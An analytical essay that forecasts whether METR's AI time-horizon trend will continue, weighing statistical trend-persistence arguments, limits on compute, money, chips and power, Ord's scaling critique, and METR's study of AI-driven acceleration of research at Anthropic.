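Anyone can pick four cases to suit an argument, so a better test is to take many trends and forecast the later part of each using only the earlier data. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, did this for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. They used every series they could find that recorded both cost and production without gaps.

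"Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress" compared six formulas for forecasting the cost of a technology. One was a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by the same proportion every year, and another was Wright's law, in which cost falls by the same proportion each time the total number of units ever made doubles. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. The square root of the logarithmic error grew by about 0.025 with each additional year forecast ahead.

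Using data up to 2009, they projected that solar electricity would cost households 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The expected error was a factor of two after 11 years and more than five after 21. Errors could grow faster in a forecast of AI capabilities, even one of only one to three years, because METR's time horizons grow about tenfold a year, while the cost of solar modules fell by only about 10% a year.

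Farmer and Lafond's study allows for such differences in speed. They started with 66 technologies, dropped 13 whose costs hadn't clearly fallen, and made 8,212 forecasts for the remaining 53, each from just six years of data. In their model, the logarithm of cost changes every year by a steady amount $\mu$ plus a random shock of typical size $K$, and the shocks accumulate. A forecast made $\tau$ years ahead from $m$ yearly changes then has a mean squared error of

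$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term in the brackets comes from the accumulated shocks and the second from error in the estimated pace. The actual squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicted, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the formula matched the errors well up to 20 years ahead. Some trends broke, but not often or sharply enough to make forecasting useless. Progress over long periods was slightly slower than forecast, though Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias up to 11 years ahead.

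They also found that faster technologies are less predictable. Across the 53 technologies, the typical yearly shock $K$ was about three quarters of a normal year's progress. If AI time horizons behaved the same way, the fuller version of their formula would imply roughly a one-in-four chance that progress would be less than half of what the trend predicts. That chance is about the same whether the forecast is for one, two or three years ahead, and whether the trend is fitted to 7 years of data or 2.6. Half the progress at METR's latest pace would mean that time horizons double every 220 days instead of every 110.

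That figure has a firmer basis than Gott's formula because it comes from thousands of forecasts. But those forecasts were about the cost of making things, and applying the figure here assumes that the length of tasks software can complete behaves similarly. The shocks may not be comparable, since METR's trend follows the best model so far, a record that can't fall the way costs can rise.

The evidence that technology trends persist comes mostly from technologies whose production kept growing. It doesn't show how AI would fare if developers stopped increasing their inputs, which is the question on which the AI debate most needs evidence. Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially for almost every technology in their database, and when it does, Moore's law and Wright's law make nearly the same forecast. If production stopped growing, Wright's law would predict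 slower progress and Moore's law would not, but the database had too few such cases to test this. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws' errors usually had the same sign and similar size, with Wright's law only slightly more accurate.

### Reasons to give the trend worse odds

Alexander picked most of his examples of wrongly predicted plateaus because the trends had continued, so they can't show how often such predictions are right. The cost studies avoid much of this bias. Many of the chemical series end in the early 1970s because a consulting firm published the book containing them in 1972, not because progress had stopped. But Farmer and Lafond selected their 53 technologies by looking at each one's whole record, so they could have excluded one that improved for a while and then got worse. Nuclear power, whose costs rose, is among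 the 13 they excluded. For several decades American experts had forecast nuclear costs at about a third of the actual figure, so experts aren't always too pessimistic.

People may also notice trends late, when the numbers have become spectacular and the end is near. Gott accepts that timing matters. He writes in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (2007) that he wouldn't use his formula at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests are there to see it begin. If nobody asks about a trend until it is at least halfway through its life, the chance that it lasts $x$ more years becomes $2t/(t+x) - 1$. For a seven-year trend, the chances of one, two and three more years drop to 75%, 56% and 40%.

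One reply is that Ord's derivation doesn't depend on when anyone looks. Another is that growth hasn't slowed in the 20 months since METR published its trend in March 2025, when the trend was about six years old. The chance of this was 78% under Gott's formula and 56% under the late-noticing version, so the outcome slightly favours Gott's formula.

The physicist Carlton Caves makes a more basic criticism in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008). He accepts that half of all things in progress are in the first half of their lives, but only when you don't know their ages. Once you know something's age, the prediction depends on how likely you thought each total lifespan was beforehand, excluding lifespans shorter than that age. This agrees with Gott's formula only if the probability you gave to each total lifespan $T$ was proportional to $1/T^2$, which favours no particular timescale.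 Caves concludes that the formula is the best bet when you can't identify any timescale, but that using it is unjustified otherwise.

Dogs have an obvious timescale, their normal lifespan. Caves listed 24 dogs that belonged to people in his department and offered Gott a $1,000 bet on each of the six that were over ten years old. Caves bet that the dog would not reach twice its age, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined. All six dogs had died by 2008, and Caves would have won every bet. Gott answers that the oldest dogs are special by definition, and that his formula applies to a dog picked at random.

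He also reports a test on the 313 heads of state and government in power on 27 May 1993. His 95% range for their remaining time in office was right for 295 of them and wrong for 17, with one undecided, which is close to the rate he predicted. But the range runs from 1/39 of the time already elapsed to 39 times it. For a seven-year trend, that is two months to 273 years, so the test gives very little support to odds for the next three years.

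AI progress could become more likely to stop as it ages if each further step needs a larger training run than the last. Ord shows that this needn't destroy the Lindy effect. If the yearly risk rises in proportion to age, but we don't know how high it is, the chances of the trend continuing are again the squares of Gott's, or 77%, 60% and 49%. The effect disappears only when the risk rises exponentially, as it does for people in later life. The risk to AI progress could plausibly rise this way, since the spending behind it has itself grown exponentially.

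In *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, a reply to Alexander, Matt Runchey objects that forecasters who extrapolate METR's trend have not said what result would make them abandon the exponential instead of adjusting its rate. He adds that a trend may end through a mechanism, such as a tipping point, that has left no trace in the data so far, and he would rather look for the conditions that such a change requires. His first objection applies even more to Lindy's law, since a single trend can end at any time without contradicting it. Forecasters can still score a 78% forecast alongside many others, though, and a bet with a fixed date requires them to say what would count as losing.

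Nearly everyone in this dispute agrees that known causes should override the rule. Alexander offers it only for cases of true ignorance, and Gott concedes that data on similar cases can give narrower ranges. When Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, Gott's formula predicted that he would serve between 3 and 4,953 more days. The records of earlier presidents narrowed that range to between 72 and 4,295 days, and adding the constitutional limit of two terms narrowed it to between 226 and 2,796, which included the 2,795 more days he served.

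Spending on AI training has a limit of this kind, because it can't grow at its recent rate for much more than a decade. The odds that the trend continues depend both on when the limit arrives and on whether it would slow growth well before then. If the limit has no effect until it arrives, Gott's formula still gives a seven-year trend a 70% chance of lasting three more years. If we know only that the trend must end at some point in the next ten years, the 41% chance that the formula gave to it lasting longer has to be redistributed over those ten years, and the chance of lasting three more years falls to 49%.

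## Looking for limits in compute, money, power, data and method

Forecasters know a good deal about what goes into a frontier model, so they needn't rely on Lindy's law alone. They can ask how fast each input has grown, how much of it the next three years would require, and which inputs might run short.

### What three more years would take

Developers get better models by using more computation in training and by finding methods that get more out of each operation. Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Training computation grows about fourfold a year, and 80,000 Hours estimates that better methods triple its effectiveness each year, so effective compute grows about twelvefold a year.

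If each input kept growing at its recent rate, this is what it would have to reach:

| Input | Growth per year | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations in the largest training run | × 4 | 5 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁸ | 8 × 10²⁸ |
| Cost of that run | × 2.5 | $4 billion | $10 billion | $25 billion |
| All AI computing power (2026 = 1) | × 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Capital spending by the four largest spenders | × 1.77 | $1.3 trillion | $2.3 trillion | $4.0 trillion |

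The 2028 training run would use about a thousand times as much computation as GPT-4. If computation grew fivefold a year (the top of the range 80,000 Hours gives for recent growth), the 2029 run would reach 10²⁹ operations. The third row is consistent with an Epoch AI finding, listed in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, or grows 3.3-fold a year.

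Single training runs look affordable in every row. Even a $25 billion run is under 1% of the spending in the last row. Most of that spending must go on other things, such as serving customers and running experiments, so total spending is a better place to look for a limit.

Efficiency is the hardest of these inputs to measure. The threefold figure assumes that the computation needed for a given performance falls tenfold every two years. DeepSeek reported spending $6 million on the final training run of its V3 model, about two years after OpenAI spent perhaps $40 million on GPT-4's. That is a 2.6-fold improvement per year, but V3 was also the better model, and some of its advantage came from things other than efficiency. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Meta expects to make its Muse model more than ten times cheaper to run within a year, but that is a company's hope about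 running costs and is weak evidence about training. The uncertainty matters a lot, because effective compute would grow eightfold a year if efficiency doubled annually and fortyfold if it rose tenfold.

### Money

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital investment in 2026, up 77% on 2025. Fitzgerald puts their latest plans at $720–740 billion. AI is the reason this spending has grown so fast, though not all of it is for AI.

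These companies used to pay for their data centres with cash from their operations. In the first nine months of 2026, their operations generated $498 billion and they invested $497 billion, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), from the Turkish finance site hisse.net. A year earlier, they had $144 billion left over. Operating cash grew by 24% over the year, while investment grew by 93%.

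The next table extends both trends, with investment growing 77% a year and operating cash growing 24% a year from an annual rate of $664 billion. The AI revenue column starts from 80,000 Hours' figure of $100 billion a year for frontier AI and triples each year. The last column assumes US output of about $30 trillion.

| | Capital spending | Operating cash | Shortfall | Frontier AI revenue | Spending as a share of US output |
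|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.73 trillion | $0.66 trillion | $0.06 trillion | $0.1 trillion | 2% |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | $0.8 trillion | $0.5 trillion | $0.3 trillion | 4% |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | $1.0 trillion | $1.2 trillion | $0.9 trillion | 8% |
| 2029 | $4.0 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $2.8 trillion | $2.7 trillion | 13% |

The financial strain already shows in 2026. Fitzgerald finds that the four companies' combined twelve-month free cash flow, the money left after operating costs and capital spending, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion. Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by issuing shares and Meta $95 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Investors reacted badly, and the four companies lost about $900 billion in market value in one day at the end of October, more than half of it at Alphabet. Carlini had named reluctant investors as one sign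 of a coming plateau.

Still, the spending forecast for 2027 looks possible to fund. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion of spending is likely. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-centre operators will spend up to $1,163 billion, which would leave them about $163 billion short. It also reports that Goldman Sachs expects them to borrow another $400 billion that year. Both spending forecasts are a little below the $1.3 trillion in the table, so they imply some slowing. Other companies may make up part of the difference. SpaceX, for example, plans to invest $278 billion in 2027, up from $88 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times.

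However, whether investors would cover a shortfall of $1.2 trillion in 2028 depends mostly on AI revenue. Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on computing in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If that share held across the industry and revenue tripled each year, AI companies would pay data-centre owners about $0.5 trillion for computing in 2028, less than half the shortfall. But 80,000 Hours reports that frontier revenue has grown faster each year, from threefold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and 5.5-fold so far in 2026. If revenue grew 5.5-fold each year, it would reach $3 trillion in 2028, enough to pay for everything in the table.

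Anthropic's results make the optimistic case look better than it did a year ago. The Indian Express reports that its revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, while its computing costs rose from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) reports that the company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, its first in the six quarters it disclosed. Its $80.7 billion net loss came mostly from a non-cash accounting charge. But Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) notes that five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue. The company has also signed agreements worth up to $807 billion for computing over the coming decade, so it could be hurt badly if a few large customers cut back.

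So 2028 is the first year in which money could plausibly hold back growth in computing. The effect on AI models would come later still, because companies would keep using the chips they already had. Chips improve about 1.6-fold a year for AI work, so even if spending on them stopped growing, the same money would buy more computing each year. Total computing power, which now triples annually, would still double in the first year of flat spending and grow 1.8-fold in the second, ignoring chips that wear out.

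### Chips and electricity

The supply of chips limits AI growth even when there is money to buy more. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes all the leading AI chips, and until recently it used most of its advanced capacity for phones, so production of AI chips could grow much faster than chip production as a whole. 80,000 Hours estimates that AI chips now take up about half of that advanced capacity. One more doubling would use it all, and after that production of AI chips could grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories.

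Those factories need lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones. 80,000 Hours thinks that ASML, at full capacity, might supply enough machines for chip production to grow by just 20% a year from 2029. With chips improving by 30% a year, computing power would then grow by about 50% a year instead of tripling. That figure rests largely on remarks by one industry analyst, Dylan Patel. Very high AI revenue could pay for more factories than anyone now plans. TSMC spent only $150 billion on capital investment in the last five years, less than Amazon will spend this year. AI chips also need fast memory, which only a few companies make, so a memory shortage could impose a similar limit sooner.

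A war over Taiwan would be much more abrupt. In February 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 25% chance of an invasion before 2030. An invasion would probably destroy most of TSMC's factories, though developers could keep improving models for a while on the chips they already had.

Electricity becomes a serious constraint at about the same time as chips. At current chip sales, 80,000 Hours expects AI to use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, and it cites other estimates of 3.5% to 8.4%. Another tenfold increase by 2030 would bring the share to about 13% in 2029 and 40% in 2030. That would require roughly 500 gigawatts of extra generating capacity in two years, while the US expects to add 160 in the four years to 2028. More efficient chips and data centres abroad would reduce the need. Developers could afford to pay two or three times as much for power because it is a small part of their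 costs, but paying more wouldn't get a power station built within a year.

Some of these delays have already begun. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity, according to Fitzgerald. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply. Spending can therefore slow because a company can't get what it wants to buy, and a slowdown of that kind isn't evidence about whether AI is still profitable.

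### Data and researchers

Developers trained the first large language models on text from the internet, and good text is running short. Reinforcement learning avoids much of this shortage because models can train on their own correct solutions. 80,000 Hours considers these solutions better for training than most of what people have published, because they record the whole chain of reasoning.

Reinforcement learning replaces a shortage of data with a need for more computation. A model learning to predict text is corrected after every word, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of words before finding out only whether its final answer was right. In one of his essays on scaling, Ord estimates that this sparser feedback cuts the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of a thousand to a million. When work is slow to check, as in business strategy, developers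 can have another model grade the answers, and 80,000 Hours sees some improvement on such work. For METR's tasks, which mostly have checkable results, data looks like the least pressing limit before 2029.

Finding better methods also takes people. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and the number of machine learning papers has been doubling roughly every two years. 80,000 Hours thinks that as discoveries get harder, keeping up the pace may take a research workforce that doubles every one to three years. It expects there to be enough people until the end of the decade, and for longer if AI can replace some of them by then. The more immediate risk to efficiency is slower growth in computing, since researchers need computers to test their ideas.

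### Why multiplied inputs give steady gains

Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by Ord, explains why so much growth in inputs has been necessary. OpenAI found in 2020 that a model's error in predicting text falls as computation rises, but extremely slowly. If accuracy $a$ is one divided by the error, the computation $C$ needed to reach it is

$$C = k\,a^{20}$$

for some constant $k$. Halving the error therefore takes $2^{20}$ times the computation, or about a million times. GPT-3 used roughly 70 times as much computation as GPT-2, and GPT-4 roughly 70 times as much as GPT-3. Better methods lower $k$, which makes every level of accuracy cheaper, but the exponent of 20 stays where it was.

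Results on tests can follow a similar pattern. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1, it showed that the model's score $s$ on a mathematics competition rose in a straight line against the logarithm of computation:

$$s = A + B \log C$$

If computation grows exponentially, $C = C_0\, g^t$, the score is $A + B\log C_0 + (B \log g)\,t$, so it rises by the same number of points each year.

Time horizons still grow exponentially because, in Ho and colleagues' fit, each equal step in capability multiplies the horizon by the same factor. The line on METR's chart will stay straight only if inputs keep multiplying. If developers instead added their starting amount of effective compute each year, the total would double in the first year, then grow 1.5-fold, then 1.33-fold, and growth in the horizon would slow too.

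One can put rough numbers on this. METR's latest doubling time of 110 days means tenfold growth a year, while effective compute grows twelvefold. If the two go on moving together, the horizon is proportional to effective compute to the power 0.93, and slower inputs would affect it like this:

| Training computation per year | Efficiency per year | Effective compute per year | Horizon doubles every |
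|---|---|---|---|
| × 4 | × 3 | × 12 | 110 days |
| × 2 | × 3 | × 6 | 153 days |
| × 1.5 | × 3 | × 4.5 | 182 days |
| × 1.5 | × 1.5 | × 2.25 | 337 days |

The third row corresponds to the ASML limit. Progress that takes two years at today's rate would take 3.3 years, within the three to five that 80,000 Hours expects if computing power grows by only 50% a year. In the last row, the same progress would take about six years, close to the five to seven that 80,000 Hours gives for a sharp slowdown in both computing and the research workforce. Even in that row, the horizon more than doubles every year, so none of these cases is a plateau.

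The weak point in this calculation is the exponent of 0.93, which is just the ratio of two growth rates. Before 2024, twelvefold growth in effective compute would have accompanied a horizon doubling every seven months, which gives an exponent of about 0.5. Reinforcement learning seems to have made each increase in inputs lengthen the horizon more. If that advantage ran out, the horizon could grow more slowly even while every input kept growing.

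### Ord's case for slowing from 2027

That is close to what Ord expects. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, February 2026), he says developers can turn computation into ability by training a larger base model, doing more reinforcement learning, or letting the finished model think for longer about each question. All three need exponentially growing inputs to give steady gains, so none can go on indefinitely. He thinks gains from the first are slowing and gains from the other two soon will. Since nobody knows whether a new way of using computation will arrive in time, he expects scaling's contribution to AI progress to fall by about half, with "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

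Ord based his timing on how much room reinforcement learning had to grow. It started as a tiny part of training, so developers could expand it much faster than their total computing power. Ord thought it could grow about tenfold before it used as much computation as the base model, and perhaps tenfold again after that. Reinforcement learning now takes up most training computation, so developers must have used up most of the first tenfold increase, and it can no longer grow much faster than training as a whole.

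He also distrusts the source of the recent gains. Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, argues that reinforcement learning helps mostly by teaching models to use longer chains of thought. According to a reader's summary, *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, he estimates that ten times as much reinforcement learning helps about as much as three times as much thinking. A developer pays for training once, but someone pays for the thinking every time the model does a task. Ord accepts that METR's horizons could keep rising through this spending, because METR doesn't penalise models for being expensive. So a bet on METR's chart could win even if he is right about the economics.

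Ben West, another participant in the thread, offered a simple version of the economic worry. If human labour costs a fixed amount per hour, a task twice as long is worth twice as much, and a model that needs more than twice the computation to do it becomes less cost-effective. West thought this too simple to be true, and asked for evidence of how a model's value changes with its abilities. Anthropic's accounts now provide some. Its computing costs fell from 201% of revenue to 55% in a year, so revenue grew faster than spending on computation. But this is one company in an exceptional year, and rising use could explain the change as well as rising ability could. OpenAI had published a chart in which its computing power and revenue both tripled each year, but Ord suspected that the revenue was funding the computing, rather than the computing generating the revenue.

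80,000 Hours sees the same problem as Ord but expects the slowdown later. It thinks larger base models, reinforcement learning, longer thinking and better software for running models as agents can all keep improving until at least 2028. Whenever one has looked close to its limit, researchers have found another, about once every one or two years. 80,000 Hours thinks this happens because researchers notice when a method stops producing gains and start looking for the next, rather than by luck.

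The evidence since February slightly favours 80,000 Hours. METR's horizon was still growing about tenfold a year in November, and using larger base models has started to improve performance again. Mythos scored well above trend on a combined set of benchmarks, and the leading explanation is that Anthropic used a much larger base model. This contradicts Ord less than it might seem, because he had expected developers to return to base models once the easy gains from reinforcement learning were gone, and his forecast was always for 2027 and after.

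Ord's forecast is also milder than it sounds. Suppose that halving the help from scaling means training computation contributes only as much as if it were growing twofold instead of fourfold. The horizon would then double every 153 days, as in the second row of the table above. That is about fivefold growth in a year, which is within the 80% range of 4-fold to 27-fold for a forecaster who expects the present pace to continue. A bet on that range would win, although a bet that the horizon will at least stay on the trend line would lose. After one year, nobody could say with much confidence whether Ord had been right.

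### Does the present method have a ceiling?

Other critics think the limit is in large language models themselves. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), doesn't expect them to lead to general intelligence, which he thinks will need a different kind of deep learning. Gary Marcus would combine deep learning with something else. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, he answered "Probably so" when asked whether AI needed a new paradigm. If they are right, more computation will bring these models closer to a level they can't pass.

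The best candidate for such a ceiling is continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training. A person in a new job gets better at it over months, but a language model's internal settings stay fixed after release, so it relies on notes and whatever fits in its working memory. One Astral Codex Ten commenter cites Steven Byrnes's argument that no amount of reinforcement learning can turn a system trained to imitate people into a true continual learner. Another replies that language models have long learned by more than imitation, and that companies have little reason to build continual learners while they replace their models every few months. Their exchange doesn't settle the question, but the lack of continual learning would probably matter most on projects that last for weeks, a length that METR's tasks are only now beginning to reach.

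In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander accepts for the sake of argument LeCun and Marcus's claim that AI needs a new method, and asks how long it would take to arrive. The transformer, the design behind all today's language models, is nine years old, and modern deep learning is about sixteen. By Lindy's law, there is a 25% chance of another advance as big as the transformer within three years, and of one as big as deep learning within about five. He thinks developers could then scale it up quickly because they already own the computers. Most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were spent on scaling up.

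These odds are a good reply to anyone who thinks a new paradigm must be decades away. They give much less support to a bet on continued growth over one to three years, because the same rule gives a 75% chance that nothing as big as the transformer arrives in that time. If language models reach a limit in 2027 that only an advance of that size could overcome, the most likely result is a plateau long enough to lose the bet. Alexander expects only a few months of confusion while companies try out ideas they already have. That seems optimistic, since nobody knows whether any of those ideas would work.

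But the trend has mostly depended on smaller advances. Alexander's list includes training on human feedback in 2022 and chains of thought in 2024, and neither replaced the transformer. Advances of that size every couple of years may be enough to continue the trend. LeCun and Marcus are also making a claim about general intelligence, and a method could fall well short of that and still keep METR's trend going through 2029. A limit counts against the bet only if it is both real and close, and neither of them has shown that it is close. In 2022, LeCun said no language model would ever learn what happens to an object on a table when you push the table, but one got it right within a few months.

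### Slowdowns that people choose

People could also choose to slow AI progress. The Indian Express reports that some companies held back training in 2026, including Anthropic, which disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called for slower development of advanced models, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). 80,000 Hours counts deliberate slowing by regulation among the biggest reasons to expect less progress, and Fitzgerald makes an exception for "pacing" in his forecast of a trillion dollars of spending.

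Short pauses hardly affect the trend. If the horizon doubles every 110 days, a one-month pause sets it back by about a quarter of a doubling, leaving it 17% lower than it would have been, which is far too small a difference for METR to detect. A pause would have to last about five months to lower a one-year forecast from its central estimate to the bottom of its 80% range. It would also have to include every leading developer, because the trend follows the best model from any of them. Developers might still catch up afterwards, since researchers would keep having ideas and builders would keep installing chips during the pause.

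A pause of that length would need a law, an agreement between governments or a serious accident, and the companies have strong financial reasons to resist it. Alphabet alone has committed to $924 billion of future purchases. Yet the pressure to slow down should increase as models get stronger, because they can do more damage when something goes wrong. Shortages of chips and power mostly threaten the last year of a three-year bet, but a government could order a halt at any time. A forecaster should estimate that risk separately, since a law that stopped training would end the trend without showing that the technology had reached a limit.

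## Allowing for AI that speeds up AI research

Shortages of money, chips and power could slow AI progress, but AI models could also speed it up by doing some of the research that produces later models. Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, describes a possible feedback loop called recursive self-improvement. If a company uses its AI for much of its coding and experiments, the next model arrives sooner and does even more of the work, so the one after that arrives sooner still.

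A one-time speedup matters much less than a continuing one. If progress doubled in speed and then held steady, three years of progress at the old rate would take 18 months, and the line on METR's chart would be steeper but still straight. If progress kept getting faster, the line would bend upward.

### When progress keeps accelerating

Divide progress into equal steps, such as doublings of the time horizon. Suppose each step makes AI good enough to multiply the speed of research by $s$. It also multiplies the work that the next step takes by $f$, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. If a developer's computers and staff stay the same, and step number $n$ takes a time $d_n$, then

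$$d_{n+1} = d_n \cdot \frac{f}{s}$$

The steps get shorter only if $s > f$. In other words, each gain has to raise the speed of research by more than it raises the difficulty of the next gain. Here is what happens to the horizon if the first doubling takes 110 days:

| | Each doubling takes | Growth in 1 year | In 2 years | In 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s = 1.2$, $f = 1.08$ | 10% less time than the last | × 14 | × 1,300 | no meaningful figure |
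| $s = f$ | the same time | × 10 | × 100 | × 1,000 |
| $s = 1.08$, $f = 1.2$ | 11% more time than the last | × 8 | × 38 | × 130 |

In the top row, successive doublings take 110 days, 99 days, 89 days and so on. Even an infinite number of these doublings would take only 1,100 days in total, so the formula stops making sense after about three years. After one year, though, growth in all three rows is well within the 4-fold to 27-fold range a forecaster should already expect, so research feedback of this strength hardly affects a one-year bet. It could decide the outcome of a three-year bet.

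Developers also keep adding computers and staff, which lets progress continue even when $s$ is less than $f$. Let $r = \log s / \log f$, the share of the rising difficulty that better AI makes up for. The other inputs then have to cover only the remaining $1-r$. If they keep growing at a steady rate, the pace of progress settles at

$$\text{pace} = \frac{\text{pace without AI's help}}{1-r}$$

With $r = 0.5$, progress settles at twice its old pace. The pace it settles at rises without limit as $r$ approaches 1, and if $r$ is 1 or more, progress never settles. If AI instead doubled researchers' speed once and never raised it again, the rising difficulty would gradually bring the pace back down, and developers would end up a fixed number of steps ahead of where they would have been without the speedup.

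A doubled pace of AI progress could be the stable result of feedback with $r = 0.5$ or a stage on the way to much higher speeds, so it doesn't prove that progress has begun to run away.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The best evidence on the strength of this feedback comes from METR's study of Anthropic. METR's researchers worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Zvi, Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for internal models, records of how efficiently it trained its models, figures on its computing and staff, and about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic refused a few requests for data.

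The data included models that outsiders had never seen. The Indian Express reports that three of them finished training between July and October 2026 and another dated from 2022. METR tracked the models' scores on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier estimated 1.7 in its technical report on the model Haiku 5.5. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

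METR repeated the analysis with different statistical methods and benchmarks, and without certain models. Rodriguez reports that almost every version still showed progress at about twice the old pace. If points on Anthropic's index correspond to time horizons as ECI points do, the faster pace would nearly halve the doubling time of Anthropic's horizons.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speed-up. Rodriguez says that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but couldn't explain why it lasted. METR's best guess, which it holds with a lot of uncertainty, is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. At 80%, Anthropic would now be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, instead of 1.9 times.

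The timing supports this, since the speed-up began around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude did from start to finish, under human supervision, also rose from almost none early in 2026 to about a quarter by August. But both facts would also fit a speed-up that had another cause and happened at the same time.

Employees' own estimates are much higher. In informal polls, those using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company equally faster. But the polls are compatible with a doubling. Suppose AI makes a share $a$ of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged.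 The overall speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{(1-a) + a/12}$$

which equals 2 when $a$ is about 0.55. The other 45% of the work, which might include waiting for experiments to finish, then limits the whole. Even if AI did its share instantly, the company would speed up only 2.2-fold.

Another estimate starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In one of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues from this figure that, under standard economic assumptions, coding tools alone make individual researchers at Anthropic more than twice as productive. This estimate is a little better than a poll because it starts from something that can be counted, but eight times as much code could easily contain much less than eight times as much useful work.

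METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, training computation, computation for experiments and data, and saw no significant ones that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view changed several times as it got more detailed information. Still, its finding fits the broader evidence on inputs, according to which money could plausibly hold back computing in 2028 at the earliest.

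### What readers can't check

METR's full report was about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers can see the speed-up in test scores, but they have to trust METR on most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure and the analysis of bottlenecks.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up research.

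Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time, and investors might like to hear that its research has doubled in speed. According to Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR isn't paid for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to models and let it use them for free.

But Anthropic also had a reason to report a low number. It had promised stronger security and monitoring once AI sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up at less than twofold, while METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private figures. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic says in its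 latest share-offering document that it has now passed the twofold threshold. This history makes it unlikely that Anthropic persuaded METR to give a high estimate.

### Other explanations for the speed-up

Toby Ord thinks the test scores show a smaller speed-up. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually produce a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for the jump, he finds progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. METR's finding about training computation doesn't refute his argument, because one unusually large run can raise scores even if computation is growing no faster overall.

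The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the scores were the main evidence Anthropic left unredacted, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. The reply is fair, but outsiders can't weigh evidence they haven't seen against Ord's calculation. A forecaster who has only the public evidence should treat 1.4 as a serious possibility.

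Anthropic may also have been catching up, because its speed-up looks smaller when you compare its models with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have started from behind, or that it had tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals. Either would make Anthropic's progress a poor guide to progress at the frontier, which is what most people are betting on. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked this explanation against public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced by METR.

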